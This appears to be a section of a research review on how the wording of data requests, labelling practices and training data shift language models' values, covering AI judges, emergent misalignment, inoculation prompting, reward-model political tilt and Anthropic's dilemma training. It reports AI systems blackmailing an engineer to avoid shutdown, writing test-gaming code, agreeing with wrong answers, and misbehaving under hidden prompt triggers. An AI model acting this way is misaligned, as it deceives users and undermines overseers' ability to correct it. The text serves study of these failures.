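Telling an AI model what its labels will be used for can also change those labels. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether answers were safe, sometimes adding a sentence about the consequences for the model that wrote the answers. On borderline answers from one set of harmful requests, every version of the sentence made every judge more lenient, by 2 to 10 percentage points. The largest change was in one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts, which fell from 33.1% to 23.3% (about 15 of 150 answers) when the prompt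 said that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that human annotators are lenient because a false accusation could harm someone. That would not explain the AI judges' leniency about release, since a missed violation should do more harm when it lets an unsafe model reach millions of users. Treiman and colleagues' participants became less tolerant of unfair offers when they learned they were training an AI. The tasks differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects, but a developer can't assume that a purpose that makes people stricter will also make an AI judge stricter.

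In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that changing a rubric could shift an AI judge's preferences and the behaviour of models trained on its labels, even when the judge still did well on standard tests.

### Contractors who use chatbots

Developers who pay for human judgments may get AI judgments anyway. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people were "let go for it all the time". Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said that its contracts prohibit this and that it removes anyone it catches.

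The report relies on a few anonymous contractors and some internal documents, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. One document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, and even a small percentage of them could supply a lot of data.

According to the documents, reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast. They may not use AI-detection software, which one document calls unreliable. The signs of AI use that reviewers look for are more useful for written critiques than for comparisons. A contractor who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice leaves no text to inspect, and can avoid suspicion by waiting a few minutes.

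Chatbot labels can do more damage than careless ones because their errors tend to go in the same direction, as do errors caused by a loaded word. Suppose that a fifth of the annotators in the first section's neutral example take their labels from a chatbot that always picks A. With β = 0.1, the trained model then gives A 38% of the time, compared with about 1% if the same fifth click at random.

A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. A developer can catch random clicking with the repeated questions that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. But a contractor who used a chatbot to answer would probably pass that check, and could even look unusually reliable.

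A developer who chooses an AI judge knows which model it is, controls the prompt, and can test other wordings. When a contractor secretly uses a chatbot, the developer doesn't know which model supplied the judgment or what the contractor asked it. The guideline may define "helpful" carefully, but the contractor might paste in only the two answers and ask which is better. The label would then reflect the chatbot's idea of a good answer, while the developer would have it recorded as a person's judgment.

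## Training experiments: how far shifted data shifts a model's values

The wording of a request can change the data that people or AI systems supply. How much this matters depends on how far a change in data shifts a model's answers, and whether the shift extends to subjects the data doesn't cover. Researchers can test both without soliciting data, by training copies of one model on different datasets and comparing their answers.

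### Opinions from ordinary datasets

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same base models on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model wrote. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

The copies still acquired different opinions. On immigration, training on WildChat raised a small Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca raised the average probability of a neutral answer by 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15. The datasets' contents explain the difference. Among the examples closest in subject to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The researchers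 suspect that WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's tendency to decline to take sides. A request that doesn't mention values can therefore still affect a model's values through the tendencies of the person or model that answers it.

Later training on standard preference data changed these opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, which fits abortion, where no stance moved by more than 13 points. On climate change, however, support rose by 20 points under PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, and by 27 points under SimPO, a newer algorithm.

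They then built preference data from 9,453 prompts, each with one supportive and one opposing answer, and marked the supportive answer as better. On immigration, training on this data raised a Llama model's support by 53 points under an algorithm called DPO, by 15 under SimPO and not at all under PPO. Under PPO, the model moved further when the researchers reduced β, the penalty described in the first section. When they marked the opposing answers as better, DPO moved the model only partway, because it had seldom given such answers before. Shapira and colleagues' analysis also predicts this result.

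So a developer's algorithm and settings can determine whether skewed preference data has any visible effect. The table in the first section assumed ideal optimisation with a weak penalty, and the PPO result shows how far a real training run can fall short of that ideal. Fine-tuning on written examples had more reliable effects, so a loaded request for examples is probably a bigger risk than a loaded request for comparisons.

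### Insecure code and its educational control

Bhatia and colleagues measured opinions on subjects that their data covered. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow data can also change a model's behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with code that contained security holes, without warning the user. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

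The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. They measured it with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and had another AI model score the answers. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and the share rose to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that GPT-4o and an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, showed the strongest effects.

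Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets.

| Dataset | What the user asks for | What the assistant supplies | Broad misalignment on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Code for a task | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | Code for the same task | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security | The same insecure code | No |

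The educational dataset is the most informative about wording because its answers are identical to those in the insecure dataset and only the users' messages differ. Betley and colleagues propose that a model learns what kind of assistant would give such an answer. Someone who secretly adds a security hole to a stranger's program probably means harm, while someone who writes one for a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. On this account, what a model learns about the assistant's character from an answer depends on the request.

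In the control, the training text included the educational request beside every answer, whereas a model normally isn't shown the advertisement, guideline or public call that produced its data. If a company asked the public for provocative facts and trained a model on the replies alone, the training text would show an assistant volunteering provocative claims. Keeping a question such as "What is true but impolite to say?" beside each reply would instead show the assistant answering what someone had asked. The experiment suggests that including the question would reduce the spread to other behaviour, though it didn't test political claims.

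Harmless answers can also produce the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on short statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. These models also gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while models trained on popular tastes did not. The models may have treated odd preferences as a sign of a contrary or hostile character. A call for unpopular opinions might have a similar side effect even if every opinion it collected was harmless.

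### How much protection the educational request gave

The educational request limited how far the insecure code affected other behaviour, but the models still learned to write it. Tan and colleagues found that the educational models produced insecure code about as often as models trained on the original dataset. They also found that adding "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the prompt made the educational models give some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but had no such effect on the model before training.

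Dubiński and colleagues tested this more fully. They put the eight questions inside a message about preparing class materials, which also said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Educational versions of GPT-4.1 almost never gave misaligned answers to the plain questions, but did so 7.1% of the time with the classroom message. Models trained on secure code almost never did so in either case. Educational versions of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom message, so the weakness depends heavily on the model.

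The rate of misaligned answers varied widely between questions. In a further run with a smaller set of training prompts, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 8% of the questions in classroom form, but to 30% of those about gender roles. In this run the researchers also replaced the original insecure code, written by Claude, with insecure code written by GPT-4.1 itself. When the training prompts kept the educational request, training GPT-4.1 on its own code eliminated the classroom effect.

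This last result fits a wider pattern that Dubiński and colleagues found in experiments with false answers to trivia questions. They sorted the training answers by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them. After training on the most probable answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned replies to 0.2% of questions when the training prompt reappeared. After training on less probable ones, the rate was 7% to 9%. People's replies to a public call will usually resemble a model's own writing less than another model's answers do, so they might leave more of these hidden effects, though the experiments used only AI-written answers.

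### Dilution can hide an effect

Data from one loaded request may hardly matter if other data outnumbers it, according to the calculation in the first section. Dubiński and colleagues' results support this for ordinary questions. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

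But when the researchers told the model to write its answers as Python code, the rate was 25%. Reducing the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% lowered the rate only to 22%. The model had apparently learned to behave well in conversation but badly in anything that looked like programming. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, cutting the rate on code-style prompts to 0.4%, though the original model's rate was zero.

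The researchers saw the same thing with recipes. They trained GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4% of its answers were misaligned when it was asked how to make one in the maritime industry.

Posts gathered through a loaded call would have recognisable features, such as their length and the slang and favourite subjects of the people who answered. If models can link bad behaviour to fish, they could presumably link a political slant to posts written in a certain style. The slant might then not show up in answers to neutrally worded political questions, which are the usual way to measure a chatbot's lean. However, the code and recipes were deliberately harmful, and posts that are merely one-sided might not have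 this effect.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour in the prompt

In October 2025 two teams turned the idea behind the educational control into a technique they called *inoculation prompting*. They added a sentence asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then left it out when they used the model.

In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model usually answered other questions in English, but often still used capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, and broad misalignment nearly disappeared. The same sentence also worked on the data about cheating at tasks and about unpopular tastes.

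Their explanation is that the added sentence makes the answers less surprising. In a simplified case where a model chooses between two answers and training rewards one of them, the push on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose a model would write insecure code 1% of the time after a plain request and 60% of the time after a request for insecure code. The initial push is then proportional to 0.99 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. Because the model has less to learn in the second case, training is less likely to change its behaviour everywhere, and much of the change that does occur can depend on the added sentence being present.

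The content of the sentence matters. A prompt describing the assistant's code as often having a subtle error prevented most of the misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. The effect doesn't depend only on meaning, though. In another experiment, training data gave a model a hidden preference for owls. A prompt about hating owls blocked this as effectively as one about loving them, while a prompt about loving birds failed.

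In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested small open models on four faults: code written only to pass a test, agreement with users' wrong answers, reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, and abusive replies. Suitable prompts reduced all four. With two of the four prompts the team tried, one model trained entirely on cheating code wrote more correct programs than before. It had apparently learned to write valid code from the examples without learning to cheat.

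Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better, which fits the explanation based on surprise. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90, depending on the task. But small changes in wording could greatly weaken the protection. In the experiment on agreeing with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but it worked much less well with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps "behave" led the model to treat the user as right, which would make its praise honest, while "respond" only affected what it said.

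### The limits of inoculation

A developer must know about a fault to describe it in a prompt. Wichers and colleagues also found signs that the protection weakens with longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested what happens when a developer overlooks some bad examples and doesn't add the sentence to them. The unwanted trait appeared more in ordinary behaviour at every error rate tested, while adding the sentence to good examples by mistake made little difference. A company using this method on replies to a public call would therefore do better to add the sentence to too many replies than too few.

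Like the educational models, inoculated models have triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and then tested it with several innocent prompts. The model gave misaligned answers when told that it was truthful or "maximally truth-seeking". It did so especially often when told that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and should reflect the tone of a post. Those words closely match lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

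Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code reacted to these prompts this way. So whether a loaded system prompt does harm can depend on the model's training data. This weakens the argument that a failure triggered by a prompt has nothing to do with training, though it doesn't show that Grok's training contained anything comparable.

Newer versions of the technique have not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) marked risky training examples with a special label. The misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt, but between 0.38 and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine, a sandbox or a simulation. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also used an invented label. The method removed the trigger for cheating on code in two of three models, but failed on agreement with wrong answers and on abusive replies.

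The technique may work better in commercial training. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, and has begun using it to train Claude. They suggest that it may have worked better there because Anthropic's models learned from their own outputs, reasoned before answering, and picked up a milder fault, cheating on tasks. Their experiments support the first two explanations for some models. But Anthropic tested its models without the training prompt, so its figure is little evidence of how much misalignment that prompt would bring back.

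### A political tilt from true statements

Training on true statements seems much safer than training on code chosen to be insecure, and asking for them is a common answer to worries about political slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested how such data affects reward models in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained base models of three sizes on each of four datasets to score true statements above false ones. The datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions, and obvious facts written by AI.

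They then had the 12 kinds of reward model score 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because all the models came from one family, Pythia, and scored the same statements.

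The models' political lean varied by topic. Each number in the table is the overall effect of political lean plus the topic's coefficient in the researchers' regression. A negative number means the models preferred the left-leaning statement. The last column covers three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. Their scores are on a different scale, so only the signs and the order of topics can be compared across columns.

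| Topic | Trained on true statements | Trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The tilt appeared even though the researchers had removed the political material they found in the data before training. They found it in about 2% of the dataset on misconceptions and in less than 1% of the others.

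Style is another possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, for example, a model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing that word. Fulay and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. On the AI-written facts, it showed the same political pattern as the larger models, so style may well explain the result for that dataset. It didn't show the pattern on the other three datasets, but this test would miss subtler differences in tone. An AI model also wrote the political statements, and in several published examples the left-leaning statement focuses on a promised benefit while the right-leaning one focuses on waste or harm.

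The pattern across topics doesn't fit well with a third explanation, popular with people on the left, that left-leaning claims are more often true. The lean was smaller on climate change, where established science bears most directly on the politics, than on labour unions, where people disagree largely about priorities. On the death penalty, right-leaning statements scored higher, and it would be odd to conclude that those are truer.

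The definition of truth could still matter, because Wikipedia and school science take their facts from universities, official bodies and established media. A model might learn to reward statements that sound like these sources, which may lean left in the topics they discuss and the language they use. The tilt could also come from the base model. Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit leanings from pretraining, and a base model trained on web text might already associate careful factual writing with left-leaning opinion. The stronger tilt in larger models fits this explanation, since they retain more of their training data.

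Fulay and colleagues did not test either of these. One test would be to swap the labels so that training rewarded the false statements. The tilt should reverse if it came from what the model had learned about truth, and remain if it came from the base model regardless of the labels. Repeating the experiment with a different family of base models would also help. Until somebody runs such tests, the finding shows only that asking for truth alone doesn't guarantee a politically neutral reward model. Whether the tilt would survive in a finished chatbot is unknown, because the researchers didn't train one.

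### When good examples change little

Training on insecure code or odd tastes changed models' behaviour far outside those subjects, but training meant to improve a model's values often carries over too little to new situations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation to misbehave. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

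The researchers then changed how they asked for the training answers. When Claude wrote its responses to the dilemmas, they gave it an extra instruction, such as to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the new model never saw it. As before, they kept only responses in which the assistant behaved well. With the best of several instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

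This experiment is close to a direct test of a solicitation. The researchers changed the wording of the request, kept the dilemmas, the contributor and the main filter the same, and measured how the finished model behaved. Results were similar when they made the datasets equal in size. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of responses, but under the better instruction it more often explained its ethical reasons. The wording affected the model by changing the responses in a way that a count of good and bad actions would have missed. The 3% probably looks somewhat better than it should, since the researchers picked the best instruction by its score on the test.

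A model that rarely misbehaves on such a test may not behave as well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

A different dataset, in which users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave advice, generalised better. It was about a tenth the size of the first dataset and much less like the test, yet training on it cut misbehaviour to about 1% and gave the best results on a broader audit. Claude had revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, and without that last revision the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the subject of the conversations wasn't enough by itself.

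Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions. The evidence favours this, but the revised answers may also have been clearer, more careful or more consistent, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these qualities from the effect of the reasons. Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AI systems behaving well, had a similar benefit. It cut one model's rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

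These successes have not settled the matter, even within Anthropic, whose interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. Emergent misalignment had broad effects, but they were also patchy. After GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, most of its answers to ordinary questions stayed normal, and bad answers became much more common when a prompt resembled the training data. In both kinds of experiment, behaviour changed most in settings similar to the training data. The change spread further when the data implied something about the assistant's character, whether by showing malice or by giving good reasons.

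Models can also learn different values from the same data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on documents about different specifications could end up with different values. A solicited dataset's effect on one model may therefore not carry over to others.

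Kutasov and colleagues varied a request to an AI system, and the others varied datasets, training prompts or algorithms. None of them varied a request to people. Balagopalan and colleagues did, but for much simpler classifiers. Doing the same for a language model might not require much data, since Dubiński and colleagues produced large changes with about 6,000 examples. A researcher could collect that many answers under each of two wordings, fine-tune a copy of one model on each set, and give both copies Bhatia and colleagues' 550 questions. The copies would also need questions phrased in the contributors' own style, where an effect would be most likely to show.
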